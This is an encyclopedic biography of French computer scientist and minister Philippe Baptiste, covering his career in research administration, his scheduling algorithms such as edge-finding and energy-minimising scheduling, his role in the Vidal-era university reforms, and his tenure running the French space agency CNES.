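# Philippe Baptiste: computer scientist, head of the French space agency and research minister

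## How did Philippe Baptiste move from research into government?

Philippe Baptiste, born in 1972, is a French computer scientist and the country's minister for higher education, research and space. He became known as a scientist for his scheduling algorithms, then spent two decades moving between laboratories, research administration, large companies and ministers' offices. He ran the national space agency, CNES, from 2021 to 2024. On 23 December 2024 he joined the government as a minister delegate, a junior minister, under the education minister, Élisabeth Borne. Olivier (2025) noted in *La composition du cabinet d’Élisabeth Borne, dirigé par Samuel Vitel* that a reshuffle in early October 2025 left him out. The president brought him back as a full minister on 12 October, and he still holds the office as of December 2026. In mid-November, Barbarit (2026) reported in *Blocages d’universités*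 on his appearance before a Senate committee to discuss the 2027 budget, during a wave of student protests.

### An engineer who turned to theory

Baptiste first trained as an engineer. The most detailed list of his degrees and posts is at the end of News Tank Éducation & Recherche's *Nous ne pouvons pas transiger avec les libertés académiques* (2025), a trade-press report on a Senate hearing. He studied at the École des Mines in Nancy from 1991 to 1994 and took a master's in computer-integrated manufacturing at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow in 1993–94. He then spent a year in Paris studying for a postgraduate diploma in computer science and operations research, the mathematics of planning with limited resources. English-language biographies say he has a degree in "civil engineering". This is probably a literal translation of *ingénieur civil des mines*, a traditional title for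 graduates of the French mining schools that does not refer to construction.

Baptiste completed his doctorate at the University of Technology of Compiègne in 1998 while working in the research department of Bouygues, a construction, telecommunications and television conglomerate. According to ERCIM News' *Philippe Baptiste Winner of the 2000 Cor Baayen Award* (2001), he helped develop optimisation applications there, as well as software libraries for scheduling problems, which involve deciding when to run each job given limited resources and deadlines.

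At the 2021 hearing on his application to run CNES, Baptiste told deputies that very applied projects at the construction group had led him to more basic questions about algorithms, which researchers had long been studying (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 55*). He said this first round trip between application and theory had shaped his whole career. He gave this neat account while applying for a job, but his later work fits it. Alongside his academic posts, he worked for the software firm ILOG and took research contracts with Thales, Microsoft, the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol and others. At one point he also worked on scheduling satellite imaging.

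In 1999 Baptiste joined CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research and the country's largest public research body. CNRS employs its own permanent researchers, who mostly work in laboratories it shares with universities and engineering schools. His first post was at Compiègne, and by the end of 2000 he had won two prizes for young researchers for his results on scheduling. He also spent about a year at IBM's Watson research centre in the United States. The ministry's biography, *The Minister for Higher Education, Research and Space*, dates that year to 2000–2001, while News Tank Éducation & Recherche gives 2001–2002. The only document from the time, the January 2001 issue of ERCIM News, says he works in Compiègne "today", which fits the later dates slightly better but doesn't settle the question.

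He next taught at École Polytechnique, the elite engineering school outside Paris, for about ten years. Most of his biographies list 2002 as his first year there, though News Tank Éducation & Recherche gives 2000, and he stopped in either 2011 or 2012. The oldest source to give both dates is *Philippe Baptiste*, a speaker's profile from his years as a ministerial chief of staff, which lists 2002 to 2011.

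### Running other people's research

Baptiste began moving into management in 2008, when he became head of the computer science laboratory at Polytechnique. The school shares the laboratory with CNRS, so he answered to both. Since 2004 he had also sat on the national committee of scientists that assesses CNRS's researchers and laboratories.

In February 2010 he moved up to direct the CNRS institute for information sciences. CNRS had ten such institutes by Baptiste's count, each a national division that steers the laboratories of one broad field. When CNES (2021) announced his appointment as its president, it credited him with creating the institute. A week earlier, he had told the deputies only that he directed it. He seems most likely to have been its founding director, which would be consistent with both accounts.

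Three years later, in spring 2013, he moved to the research ministry to head its department for research and innovation strategy. This was his first job inside the ministry, in the permanent administration, where officials prepare the state's research priorities. After about a year, in June 2014, he returned to CNRS as deputy director general in charge of science across the whole organisation, a post he held until January 2016.

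Baptiste was in his early forties and no longer mainly a researcher. He explained why he made the change much later, when he took over the ministry. "I am a researcher, first and foremost", he told the staff in his speech, *Discours de passation des pouvoirs* (Baptiste, 2024). He said he had taken on collective responsibilities because those who do research and love it should be the ones to defend it in society.

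### Start-ups and an oil company

Baptiste also told the deputies in 2021 that he had taken part in creating several energy start-ups, but neither he nor CNES, in its announcement, named them. One may be Ergelis, a firm set up in 2004 near Paris that remotely manages heating and air conditioning in hospitals and commercial buildings, using algorithms meant to keep energy bills down. Zonebourse's *Philippe Baptiste*, a page on a financial information site, lists him as one of the firm's four founders. The field matches his statement and the work is close to his research, but the link rests on a single entry in an aggregator's database. The other start-ups remain unidentified. He reported no direct shareholdings in any company in the declaration of interests he signed in November 2025 for HATVP, the authority that checks the finances and interests of French officials.

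His only senior post in a large industrial company was at Total, the oil and gas group now called TotalEnergies. He joined in February 2016 as chief scientist and became the group's first chief technology officer. He says he reorganised all of its research and development, which allowed it to launch ambitious projects, notably on carbon storage. He had been there about fifteen months when Emmanuel Macron won the presidency in May 2017 and a new government needed staff.

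### Chief of staff to Frédérique Vidal

Frédérique Vidal became minister for higher education and research in that government. Baptiste was confirmed as her chief of staff on 2 June 2017 (Research Professional News, *Baptiste confirmed for research minister’s team*, 2017). His deputy, Nicolas Castoldi, came straight from CNRS.

A ministerial cabinet in France is the minister's personal staff, not a meeting of ministers as in Britain, and is separate from the permanent administration. The minister picks its members, who are named in the official journal and normally leave when the minister does. The Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Space lists fourteen people in Baptiste's current cabinet, with separate advisers for universities, student life, the budget, Parliament, research, the press and speeches. Such advisers prepare decisions, negotiate with other ministries and pass the minister's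 instructions to the administration. The chief of staff runs the team and controls much of what reaches the minister's desk. The position is powerful but carries no formal authority, because the minister signs decisions and answers to Parliament, so it is hard to tell afterwards who was behind a given measure.

The question matters in Baptiste's case because two of the most contested university reforms of Macron's first term date from these years.

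One was the admissions law of March 2018, together with Parcoursup, the national platform through which French school leavers apply to higher education. Anyone who passes the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving examination, has a right to go to university, but popular courses have more applicants than places. Previously, if the priority rules didn't settle who got a place, a lottery did. The new law let universities rank applicants by comparing their school records with published expectations for each course. Universities could also admit weaker applicants on condition that they took remedial classes. Non-selective courses still had to admit every applicant if they had enough places.

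The quarrel was mainly about whether this amounts to selection. Supporters replied that a lottery was the worst possible way to share out scarce places, and that badly prepared students tend to fail in the first year. Opponents argued that a ranking that decides who gets a scarce place is selection whatever the law calls it, and that it works against pupils from weaker schools. Both descriptions of the mechanism are accurate, and the two sides really disagree about whether the state should have added places instead. Baptiste was still raising the subject in June 2026, when he told senators that the system was hypocritical because it "selects by failure", according to Public Sénat's *Excellence des universités* (2026).

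The other measure raised tuition fees for students from outside the European Union, who had paid the same as French students, about €170 a year for a bachelor's degree and €243 for a master's. From autumn 2019, the standard rates for new arrivals became €2,770 and €3,770. The government argued that these students would still pay well below the real cost of their courses, and that the money would finance scholarships and a better welcome. Student unions and many academics objected that the rise would shut out poorer applicants, especially from Africa, and a good number of universities used their powers to exempt students from it.

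### What can be put down to him

There is direct testimony about Baptiste's role in Parcoursup, but it is limited. At the 2021 hearing, the committee's chairman, Roland Lescure, thanked him for his "important role" in launching the platform, which he called one of the emblematic reforms of "our" five-year term. Lescure belonged to the governing majority and was praising Baptiste, so he had no reason to play down the role, and he did not say what Baptiste had done. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy, said at the same hearing that he had seen Baptiste at work on "very delicate operations" for the government, but did not name them. In his opening account of his career, Baptiste did not mention the reforms. He described the job chiefly as one in which he had followed space policy, as one would expect from a candidate to head a space agency.

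There is less evidence about Baptiste's role in the fees. He was chief of staff when the plan was drawn up, and it is hard to imagine that it bypassed him. But the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, announced it in November 2018, and no public statement describes a specific role for Baptiste in its design. It is fair to hold him responsible for serving the policy, though the evidence does not show that he devised it.

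Baptiste left Vidal's cabinet on 15 April 2019, before the new fees took effect, and Castoldi replaced him. AEF info's *Cabinet de Frédérique Vidal* (2019) reported that Pauline Pannier became deputy chief of staff that month. She now runs Baptiste's cabinet. Vidal remained minister for another three years, until the reshuffle covered in Research Professional News' *Physicist Sylvie Retailleau replaces Frédérique Vidal in post-election reshuffle*.

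What he did next is slightly unclear. AEF info's *Philippe Baptiste quitte ses fonctions de directeur de cabinet de Frédérique Vidal* (2019) reported that he was going to a job in the private sector but did not name the employer. No such job appears in his official biography or in the list kept by News Tank Éducation & Recherche. By November 2019 he was back in government service, and he advised Prime Minister Édouard Philippe on education, higher education and research until July 2020. His declaration to HATVP shows that for most of that year he was also on the payroll of CNRS as a research director. CNRS had most likely lent him to the prime minister's office, a common arrangement for advisers.

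In November 2020 he became a partner in the Boston Consulting Group's data science and artificial intelligence unit. He stayed for about five months, earning roughly €110,000 net, and left in April 2021 to head CNES.

### Too corporate, or one of their own?

When Baptiste became a minister in December 2024, UNEF, one of France's main student unions, called the appointment bad news for public higher education. Its undated statement, *Suppression du ministère de l’Enseignement supérieur*, dates from the last days of December or shortly after, since it responds to the new government and calls for protests on 16 January. The union said that, given his time at Total, Bouygues and IBM, he did not seem to care about public service or lasting funding for universities. It also expected similar policies from him because he had run the office of the minister who introduced selective university admissions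 and higher fees for foreign students.

The complaint about his corporate background is the weaker of the two. At Bouygues he was a doctoral student with an engineer's job, and at IBM he spent about a year in a research laboratory. His posts at Total and the consultancy were senior, but he held them for less than two years combined, compared with well over a decade at CNRS, Polytechnique and the ministry. Past employers are also weak evidence of someone's views on public funding. The complaint about the Vidal years is stronger. UNEF was careful to attribute the measures to Vidal, but inferred that Baptiste was unlikely to undo reforms when he had organised the work behind them.

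Baptiste used much the same facts to argue the opposite. In the handover speech he described himself as someone from civil society who had accepted a political post, and said he already knew the ministry from both its administration and its cabinet. A newcomer would have needed months to learn how the budget, the universities and the research bodies fit together. But his familiarity with the ministry is an argument for his competence, and it does not answer a union that objects to the policy.

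His background had already drawn criticism in 2021, when Macron chose him to head CNES and critics objected that he had no experience of the space sector. SpaceWatch.Global (2021) called him a surprise nomination, and Space Intel Report's *Incoming head of French space agency CNES* reported criticism of his "atypical" profile as a researcher and mathematician. Jean-Luc Lagleize, the deputy who reported on his candidacy, also called his profile "atypical" but counted this in his favour.

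UNEF also objected to the rank of the post, since a minister delegate under the education minister looked like a demotion for the universities. Baptiste reminded his staff of a precedent from 1988, when Lionel Jospin held the senior post and Hubert Curien was attached to him for research. He said the comparison "invites humility". Curien, a physicist, had run both CNRS and CNES before he became a minister.

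## What did his research on scheduling achieve?

Baptiste studied how a general-purpose program can find the best timetable for a factory or a building site and prove that no better one exists. In this practical work he mostly extended other people's methods, above all to tasks that can stop and resume. He also studied which scheduling problems a computer can solve exactly without the running time becoming impractically long as the number of tasks grows. These theoretical results are more his own, since he found efficient exact algorithms for several problems that had been open for years.

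In a scheduling problem, each task has a duration, an earliest start and a deadline, and it needs a resource while it runs. The resource may handle one task at a time, like a crane, or have a fixed capacity that several tasks share, like a team of workers. A schedule must respect these limits and usually also minimise something, most often the makespan, the time when the last task ends.

### Deduction and guesswork

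In constraint programming, the user describes a problem and a separate program, the solver, looks for a solution. The description lists the unknowns (here, the start times), the values each can take and the constraints between them. The solver alternates between removing values that the constraints rule out and trying values that remain.

Constraint propagation removes values that no solution can contain. Claude Le Pape, who worked with Baptiste at Bouygues, gives a simple example in his tutorial (Le Pape, in *Constraint-Based Scheduling*). If task A must precede task B and A cannot finish before noon, B cannot start before noon. If B takes two hours, it cannot end before 2 p.m., which may delay other tasks.

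When the solver can deduce nothing more, it has to search. It assumes, for example, that a certain task goes first on a certain machine, and propagates the consequences. If some task then has no possible start time left, the assumption was wrong, and the solver backtracks and tries another. Baptiste's lecture slides (Baptiste (2006), in *Constraint Based Scheduling*) describe how to use this search to find the shortest schedule. The solver repeatedly checks whether a schedule exists below some limit, and uses each result to halve the gap between the best schedule found and the proven minimum.

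Propagation alone is not enough to solve scheduling problems. Even with a single machine, deciding whether uninterruptible tasks fit their time windows is NP-hard, which means no known method keeps its running time below a fixed power of the number of tasks in every case. Removing every impossible value would be as hard as solving the problem outright. Designers therefore have to decide how much deduction to do at each step, since more deduction takes longer but leads to fewer wrong guesses.

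### Three tasks on one machine

Edge-finding is a propagation rule that looks at whole groups of tasks. Suppose that three tasks share a machine and none of them can be interrupted:

| Task | Duration | Earliest start | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Comparing tasks A, B and C two at a time doesn't rule out any order, because either task in each pair could go first.

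If A were not last of the three, B or C would be. Both have a deadline of 9, so the machine would have to fit 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 units of work between time 0 and time 9, which is impossible. A must therefore come last. B and C need 7 units between them and neither can start before time 1, so A cannot start before time 8. Its own deadline means it cannot start after time 10. The solver has cut A's possible start times from eleven to three without guessing.

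The general rule covers any group of tasks and any task A outside the group. If the earliest start among all these tasks, plus their total duration, is later than the last deadline in the group, A must run after the whole group. A's new earliest start is then the largest value obtained by adding the total duration of any subset of the group to that subset's earliest start. A mirror-image rule finds tasks that must come before a group and brings their deadlines forward.

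With thirty tasks, there are billions of ways to choose a group and a task outside it, too many to check one by one. Jacques Carlier and Éric Pinson found an algorithm that makes all the deductions in about n² steps for n tasks. It first builds a schedule for the machine as if every task could be interrupted, always running the available task with the nearest deadline, and then calculates the new bounds from that schedule.

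Carlier and Pinson introduced edge-finding, and Wim Nuijten formalised it within constraint programming in 1994, according to the literature review in *Fragment-Free Constraint Programming for the Preemptive Flexible Job Shop Scheduling Problem* (Boyer and Salazar-Aguilar, 2026). Baptiste began working on it shortly afterwards.

### What Baptiste added

His first contribution, in 1995, was to prove that the new bound edge-finding gives a task is exactly the earliest time the task could start if all the other tasks on the machine were interruptible. Martin and Shmoys published the same characterisation in 1996, as Baptiste and Le Pape acknowledged in *Edge-Finding Constraint Propagation Algorithms for Disjunctive and Cumulative Scheduling* (1996). The result holds for one machine considered on its own, with the time windows known at that moment.

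It also suggested how to handle tasks that really can be interrupted, which researchers had largely neglected. These are awkward because they may run in scattered time slots, so a start time and a duration don't determine when they run. In 1994 Baptiste had tried the simplest technique, a timetable recording when the machine is busy, and found it slow even on easy problems.

Le Pape and Baptiste (1998), in *Resource constraints for preemptive job-shop scheduling*, adapted edge-finding to interruptible tasks by reasoning about the order in which tasks end. If A in the example is interruptible, it can start at time 0, pause for B and C, and finish afterwards, so the bound of 8 on its start no longer holds. But by the same arithmetic as before, A must still end last, when the machine has done all 11 units of work. It therefore cannot end before time 11, whereas its duration alone would have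 allowed it to end at 4. Their algorithm makes all such deductions in about n² steps and also handles mixtures of interruptible and uninterruptible tasks.

The pair also worked on a complementary rule, which shows that a task cannot be first or last in a group even when its exact place is unknown. Other researchers already knew the rule, but Baptiste and Le Pape's 1996 paper presented what they believed was the first algorithm to apply it completely in n² steps.

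Baptiste and Le Pape added the group reasoning to Ilog Schedule, a commercial tool, and reported speeds in the same range as those of specialised algorithms in *A Theoretical and Experimental Comparison of Constraint Propagation Techniques for Disjunctive Scheduling* (1995). This mattered to industrial users, who often have constraints of their own that specialised algorithms do not allow for.

The 1996 paper gives fuller figures, for ten standard test problems known as job shops. Each has ten jobs and ten machines, and each job consists of ten tasks in a fixed order, one per machine. The software had to find the shortest schedule and prove that it was the shortest. It managed this for all ten problems, in between 80 seconds and a little over eight minutes. Baptiste and Le Pape also reported results for the same problems with interruptible tasks, and there nine of the ten were solved. Four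 of the problems show the range:

| Problem | Shortest schedule, no interruptions | Backtracks | Seconds | Shortest schedule, interruptible | Backtracks | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT10 | 930 | 13,684 | 185 | 900 | 140,903 | 5,660 |
| ABZ5 | 1,234 | 19,303 | 227 | 1,203 | 1,192,553 | 42,173 |
| LA20 | 902 | 40,597 | 407 | 871 | 2,779 | 152 |
| ORB3 | 1,005 | 36,729 | 488 | between 971 and 973 | unsolved | unsolved |

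Allowing interruptions shortened the best schedule by 2% to just over 4% in the nine solved cases. It usually made the search longer, with ABZ5 taking almost twelve hours, but LA20 became much easier to solve. The two sets of runs used different computers and software, so their times are not directly comparable.

These tables show that the approach worked as a whole, but not how much edge-finding contributed, because they include no runs without it. Baptiste's 2006 slides include one small comparison. On a problem labelled BDG, the solver backtracked 176 times when it compared tasks in pairs and only 14 times with edge-finding. But it took 0.5 seconds with edge-finding and 0.3 without, because on a problem that easy the extra deductions took more time than they saved.

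Baptiste, Le Pape and Nuijten also studied resources that several tasks share. A common technique is to count "energy", the amount of resource multiplied by time. Suppose a job needs two workers for seven hours in a row, somewhere between hour 0 and hour 10. If it runs as early as possible, five of its hours fall between hours 2 and 7. If it runs as late as possible, four of them do. So the job needs at least eight worker-hours in that interval. If the minimum needs of all the jobs add up to more than the team can supply in the interval, no schedule exists.

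Others had already developed this kind of reasoning. In a 1999 paper, the three men analysed looser versions of the problem, in which a task may use varying amounts of the resource over time. These versions are quicker to check, and if one of them has no solution, neither does the original problem.

Baptiste, Le Pape and Nuijten then brought the methods together in a 198-page book, *Constraint-Based Scheduling* (2001). Four of its eight main chapters are about propagation for resources, and three apply the methods to particular problems. Researchers now usually cite the book for the version of edge-finding that handles interruptible tasks.

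### Which problems have efficient algorithms?

Baptiste's theoretical papers classify scheduling problems as either NP-hard or solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps an algorithm needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of tasks. For many of these problems, nobody knew which category applied.

One problem Baptiste studied was how to schedule a machine that has more work than it can finish on time. Each job has a weight for its importance, and the goal is to minimize the total weight of the late jobs. This is NP-hard in general. Baptiste (1999), in *Polynomial time algorithms for minimizing the weighted number of late jobs*, proved that it can be solved in polynomial time when all the jobs take equally long, even if they become available at different times. For n jobs, his algorithm needs about n⁷ steps, or n¹⁰ if the jobs can be interrupted.

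For uninterruptible jobs, only a few start times matter. If every job in a schedule is moved as early as it will go, each one starts either when it becomes available (its release time) or immediately after another job. Every start time therefore equals some job's release time plus a whole number of job lengths. For n jobs, this gives about n² candidate times, however long the planning period is. The algorithm can then use dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem, stores the answers and combines them into answers for larger parts.

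A factory would not run an algorithm that takes n⁷ steps, because 100 jobs could require up to a hundred trillion steps. The result is valuable because it shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so others can look for a faster algorithm. For interruptible jobs, Chrobak, Dürr and colleagues (2014) cut the number of steps from n¹⁰ to n⁵ in *Preemptive Scheduling of Equal-Length Jobs to Maximize Weighted Throughput*, and another version of the paper, *Preemptive Scheduling of Equal-Length Jobs*, reaches n⁴.

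Baptiste and three co-authors later extended the uninterruptible case to several identical machines, but the running time rises quickly, from n⁷ for one machine to n¹³ for two. Heeger and Molter (2025) proved in *Minimizing the Number of Tardy Jobs with Uniform Processing Times* that the problem is NP-hard when the number of machines is unlimited, and that the exponent almost certainly has to depend on that number. Someone may still find a smaller exponent for a given number of machines.

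The other problem concerns saving energy. A processor uses one unit of energy per unit of time while it is on, even when idle. It uses almost none while asleep, but waking it takes a fixed amount, L. The least energy an idle gap can use is therefore its own length or L, whichever is smaller, and the best schedule tends to have few, long gaps. Sandy Irani and Kirk Pruhs, in a survey of power-saving algorithms, had called this problem the "most intellectually intriguing question" in their area.

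In *Scheduling Unit Tasks to Minimize the Number of Idle Periods*, Baptiste (2005) solved it for tasks that each take one unit of time. He again limited the start times first, here to those within n units of some release time or deadline, which gives about n² candidates. He then tried the task with the latest deadline at each candidate time. Tasks released by then can all go before it, because any still waiting could swap places with it without either missing its deadline. Tasks released later go after it. This splits the problem into two smaller ones of the same kind. Each subproblem is defined by a start time, an end time and a number of tasks, so there are about n⁵ of them. Trying n² positions in each takes about n⁷ steps in total.

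He could not yet handle tasks of different lengths in polynomial time. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Minimum Energy Scheduling* (Baptiste, Chrobak and Dürr, 2009) solved the problem for any mixture of lengths in n⁵ steps, provided tasks can be interrupted, and reduced the count for unit tasks to n⁴. The main change was to store how far a schedule can reach with a given number of gaps, instead of the lowest cost for each stretch of time, as Baptiste's earlier method did. There are at most n – 1 useful gaps but far more possible times, so the table of stored answers is much smaller. For 100 unit tasks, the worst case falls from a hundred trillion steps to a hundred million. If tasks of different lengths cannot be interrupted, the problem is NP-hard, so this result is close to the limit of what an efficient exact method can do.

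### Prizes and present use

Baptiste won his two prizes for the early part of this work. In Dublin in November 2000, ERCIM, a European consortium of computing research institutes, gave him the Cor Baayen Award as the most promising young researcher in computer science and applied mathematics. In announcing the award, ERCIM mentioned both his constraint-programming software and the open problems he had settled (ERCIM News). The French operations research society gave him the Robert Faure prize, awarded every three years to a French-speaking researcher under 35. ERCIM dates that prize to 2000, while other sources give 1999.

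The work on interruptible tasks is still in use. In November 2026, Boyer and Salazar-Aguilar studied a harder version of the job-shop problem, in which the solver must also choose a machine for each task. They extended the edge-finding rule from the 2001 book to tasks that do not yet have a machine. Their program found schedules and proved them optimal for 180 of 276 test problems within ten minutes each, compared with 102 within an hour for the previous best method. Besides Baptiste's rule, the program relies on a 2023 model by Juvin and colleagues, faster data structures by Petr Vilím and a modern commercial solver. There is still good reason to keep using the rule, because Juvin and colleagues had shown that it gives the tightest possible time bounds for interruptible tasks on one machine.

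*On Inferring Cumulative Constraints* (Sidorov, 2026) has a looser connection, citing the 1999 paper with Le Pape and Nuijten for a basic hardness result. Sidorov's method derives extra constraints before the search begins. If four tasks need 5, 3, 2 and 4 units of a resource with capacity 7, no three of them fit together, so the solver can add the rule that at most two run at once. The method produced 25 new lower bounds on standard test problems. Baptiste had worked on a similar idea with Nicolas Bonifas. Their paper on redundant cumulative constraints, which also add derived limits on shared resources, appeared in 2018, when Baptiste was already running a minister's office.

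### Is this artificial intelligence?

Official biographies call Baptiste a specialist in artificial intelligence. That is fair in the traditional sense of the term, since the field has long included automated reasoning and search, and he and Le Pape presented their 1995 paper at its main international conference.

Today most people take "AI" to mean machine learning. A machine-learning system adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to fit examples, then makes predictions about new cases, sometimes wrongly. A constraint solver of the kind Baptiste worked on needs no examples. People write down the rules, and the solver returns a schedule that obeys all of them, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. His scheduling papers are good evidence that he understands algorithms and the limits of computation, but they do not make him an expert on the language models he now has to discuss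 as a minister.

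## What did he do as head of the French space agency?

Baptiste ran CNES from 14 April 2021 until he joined the government. He reorganised the agency, increased its support for start-ups, and helped prepare France's positions in the European Space Agency (ESA). During his term, Europe lost the ability to launch its own large satellites and began to regain it only in July 2024, when the Ariane 6 rocket first flew. He did not control most of these events. The economy ministry pushed hardest for the increased focus on start-ups, while ESA and the manufacturer, ArianeGroup, were in charge of most of Ariane 6.

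### Three ministers and a board

CNES dates from 1961 and has about 2,400 staff. It plans and manages French scientific and military space projects, but it has no research laboratories and relies on outside laboratories and companies. It represents France at ESA, an intergovernmental body that had 22 member states during Baptiste's term, and pays the French contribution. It also runs Europe's main launch site, at Kourou in French Guiana. Rapin (2024), a senator, explained in *Rapport d’information sur le financement de la recherche spatiale* that ESA pays two-thirds of the fixed costs of keeping the site in working order. CNES (2025) put its 2024 budget at €2,237 million, including €864 million for ESA.

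The ministers for defence, research and space supervise the agency, CNES. The government proposes its budget to Parliament, and ministers commit France's money at ESA's funding meetings. Seven government representatives sit on its board. Under the decree on CNES, which the Ministère des Armées publishes, the board sets the rules on staff pay and authorises certain international negotiations. It can delegate other matters, such as lawsuits, to the agency's president within limits it sets.

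The president therefore runs the agency and proposes programmes, but cannot set French space policy. He also has some powers of his own. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, he polices the operation of the Kourou site on behalf of the state. He can also take urgent safety measures under the law on space operations.

### Five priorities and one rival

At Baptiste's hearing on 7 April 2021, one deputy pointed out that Jean-Yves Le Gall's term as the agency's president had expired fourteen months earlier. The programme Baptiste put forward is in the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires économiques* (2021).

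His first priority was satellite data, which was becoming far more plentiful and cheaper to produce. He wanted French and European companies to store and process it before Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba took the market. He also wanted CNES to answer start-ups quickly, though "not necessarily favourably", and to help them with expertise, investors and public contracts. He promised to support the Ariane 6 launcher and to give priority to Prometheus, a cheap reusable engine for its successors. His other two priorities were military space and science, especially climate observation. He also backed a European satellite network for broadband internet.

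Deputies asked how Europe could catch up with SpaceX. Baptiste acknowledged that the company had won its bet on reusable rockets, but he thought technology explained only part of its lead. He said SpaceX had so many launches for public customers that it could charge commercial customers little more than the cost of one more flight. He also said that NASA had designed the first versions of SpaceX's Merlin engines, but SpaceX developed the engine itself, drawing on earlier NASA work.

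The United States also spent far more, by his estimate almost ten times as much per inhabitant as Europe. His other explanation was "geographic return", the ESA rule that a country's companies should receive work in line with what the country pays. This spreads a rocket's suppliers across the continent, whereas Musk, he joked, only had to bring iron ore into his factory. Baptiste thought the rule made sense for large missions such as telecommunications, but wanted to relax it for rockets or balance the work over several programmes. Rapin recommended a similar reform in 2024.

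Europe's own choices also mattered. In 2014, ESA's members decided to build Ariane 6, a rocket that flies only once. French officials already knew well before Baptiste took over the space agency that European launchers were not competitive enough. The Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, had warned of this in 2014 and repeated the warning in its *Rapport public annuel 2019* (Cour des comptes, 2019).

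### Doing less in-house

The agency's 2022–2025 objectives contract with the state came more than a year late. Officials had waited for a new president, then for four government inspectorates to review the agency. Baptiste and three ministers signed the contract on 6 April 2022, according to the text CNES (2024) put online.

The main change was for CNES to do less itself and commission more from others. Where companies were capable, CNES was to describe what it needed and let them choose the technology. The share of project costs that CNES spent outside the agency was to grow by 8% from its starting level by 2025. The contract also set a target of helping more than 40 start-ups a year.

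The Cour des comptes (2023) reports in *Le Centre national d'études spatiales (CNES)* that the economy ministry pressed for this policy after taking over space policy from the research ministry in July 2020. CNES staff had drawn up their own strategy before Baptiste arrived, and it did not include this change. The defence and research ministries wanted to limit the change, and the final text allowed CNES to keep running complex scientific projects itself. Baptiste had argued at his hearing for more help for start-ups, so he probably supported the policy, but he did not originate it.

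Scientists objected before the contract was signed. In an open letter in Le Monde on 28 December 2021, about sixty members of the Academy of Sciences, including several Nobel laureates, criticised the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, for putting industry first. They feared that CNES might have to cancel every scientific project due to start in the next four years. Baptiste said in CNES's annual report for 2021 that the arrival of new companies sometimes caused worry, "and we must respond to it".

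The agency's unions followed with their own open letter on 18 May 2022. They complained that the contract sacrificed long-term research to risky private ventures, according to Research Professional News' *Unions criticise French space agency’s pivot towards startups*.

The auditors saw less of a break with the past. CNES had always developed new fields and then left them to industry, and at least 60% of the spending on its twenty most expensive projects already went outside the agency. But they shared the concern that CNES might lose its expertise if it did less of the work itself. They also noted that CNES said it could not find money for new scientific missions, despite its large budget. This is less severe than the mass cancellation the academicians feared, but it supports their view that science was under pressure.

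The contract included a provisional budget, in millions of euros:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA contribution | 1,175 | 1,174 | 1,142 | 1,147 | 1,157 |
| National programme | 1,330 | 1,383 | 1,308 | 1,282 | 1,337 |
| Total | 2,505 | 2,557 | 2,450 | 2,429 | 2,494 |

The state's core space research funding was due to rise every year, but temporary recovery money and other income were due to fall, so the total would stay almost flat. The 2024 budget that CNES later published was about €190 million below this plan. Rapin noted that the government had cancelled €193 million of space research funding in February 2024. This cut probably explains much of the gap, although the two budgets may not count exactly the same things.

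ESA's ministers met in November 2022 to fund its next programmes. France pledged €3.2 billion, up from €2.7 billion in 2019, but Germany again pledged more, €3.5 billion. CNES had helped prepare the French position and assess companies' proposals, while the government decided what to spend. Baptiste called the meeting "a great success" in CNES's annual report for 2022.

Baptiste had more direct responsibility for the agency's internal reorganisation, which took effect on 1 January 2022. It brought all the technical specialists, about 40% of the staff, into one directorate and gave a new strategy directorate wide responsibilities. The change worried employees, and the auditors criticised CNES for having no formal plan to help staff through it.

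### Money for start-ups

The government set aside €1.5 billion for space in France 2030, the investment plan that President Macron announced in October 2021, and decided what the money was for. CNES was to carry out the space part with the economy ministry and Bpifrance, the public investment bank, according to CNESmag (2024), the agency's magazine. The academicians had asked for some of this money to go to research projects.

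CNES already had several ways of helping young companies. Its Connect by CNES service, created in 2016, put them in touch with the agency's engineers. In 2021 CNES added SpaceFounders, a training and support programme run with the German space agency, and TechTheMoon, for companies planning activities on the Moon. It also backed CosmiCapital, an investment fund for space companies.

In an interview published by CNES (2024), Baptiste said he wanted the agency to help companies gain skills quickly and to get new services or tools in return. He warned that CNES could not work with everyone and would need clear rules.

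The auditors found in January 2023 that those rules were still missing. CNES had not formally settled the terms of its technical help, including who paid for it. The auditors recommended a clear policy to prevent established companies from getting public support for work they could have funded themselves. CosmiCapital and SpaceFounders had so far produced limited results, which the auditors attributed to investors' lack of interest in space and a poorly organised European market.

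CNES (2025) counted 146 newcomers it had assisted in 2024, well above the target of 40 start-ups, although that figure also includes large groups. The target was easy to meet, since CNES had told the auditors it was already helping about one start-up a week. Neither number measures how many companies found customers or survived.

The policy also covered small rockets. In July 2022 CNES shortlisted seven companies, including ArianeGroup's subsidiary MaiaSpace and the German firm Isar Aerospace, to launch them from a disused pad at Kourou. CNES was offering the site and shared facilities, while the companies had to develop the rockets. None had flown from there when Baptiste left. The auditors did not expect small rockets, even if they succeeded, to make up for the work Kourou would lose when it switched from Ariane 5 to Ariane 6, which needs less activity at the base.

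### A year without a heavy rocket

Ariane 6 was meant to fly in 2020. By the time of Baptiste's hearing, the date had slipped to mid-2022, and the rocket took off on 9 July 2024. About half of the four-year delay had built up before he arrived.

ESA managed the programme for its member states, and ArianeGroup, owned by Airbus and Safran, developed the rocket. CNES was responsible for building the launch pad, so it had some part in the delays. The auditors found that in 2020, the year before Baptiste took over, CNES's main projects were on average 6.5 months behind schedule, up from three months in 2019. They cited the pandemic and difficulties with several projects, including the Ariane 6 ground facilities.

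Meanwhile Europe was running out of alternatives. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia stopped launching its Soyuz rockets from Kourou. The smaller European rocket Vega C failed that December and stayed grounded for nearly two years. Ariane 5 made its last flight in July 2023, leaving Europe with no heavy rocket of its own for a year. ESA had to launch its Euclid space telescope on a SpaceX Falcon 9.

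The gap also cost CNES money. The number of launches at Kourou had been falling even before the war, and under its contract to support them, the agency bore the loss when there were few. The auditors wanted CNES to share that risk. Modernising the site was costing more than planned, and ESA's members agreed in 2022 to cover part of the excess.

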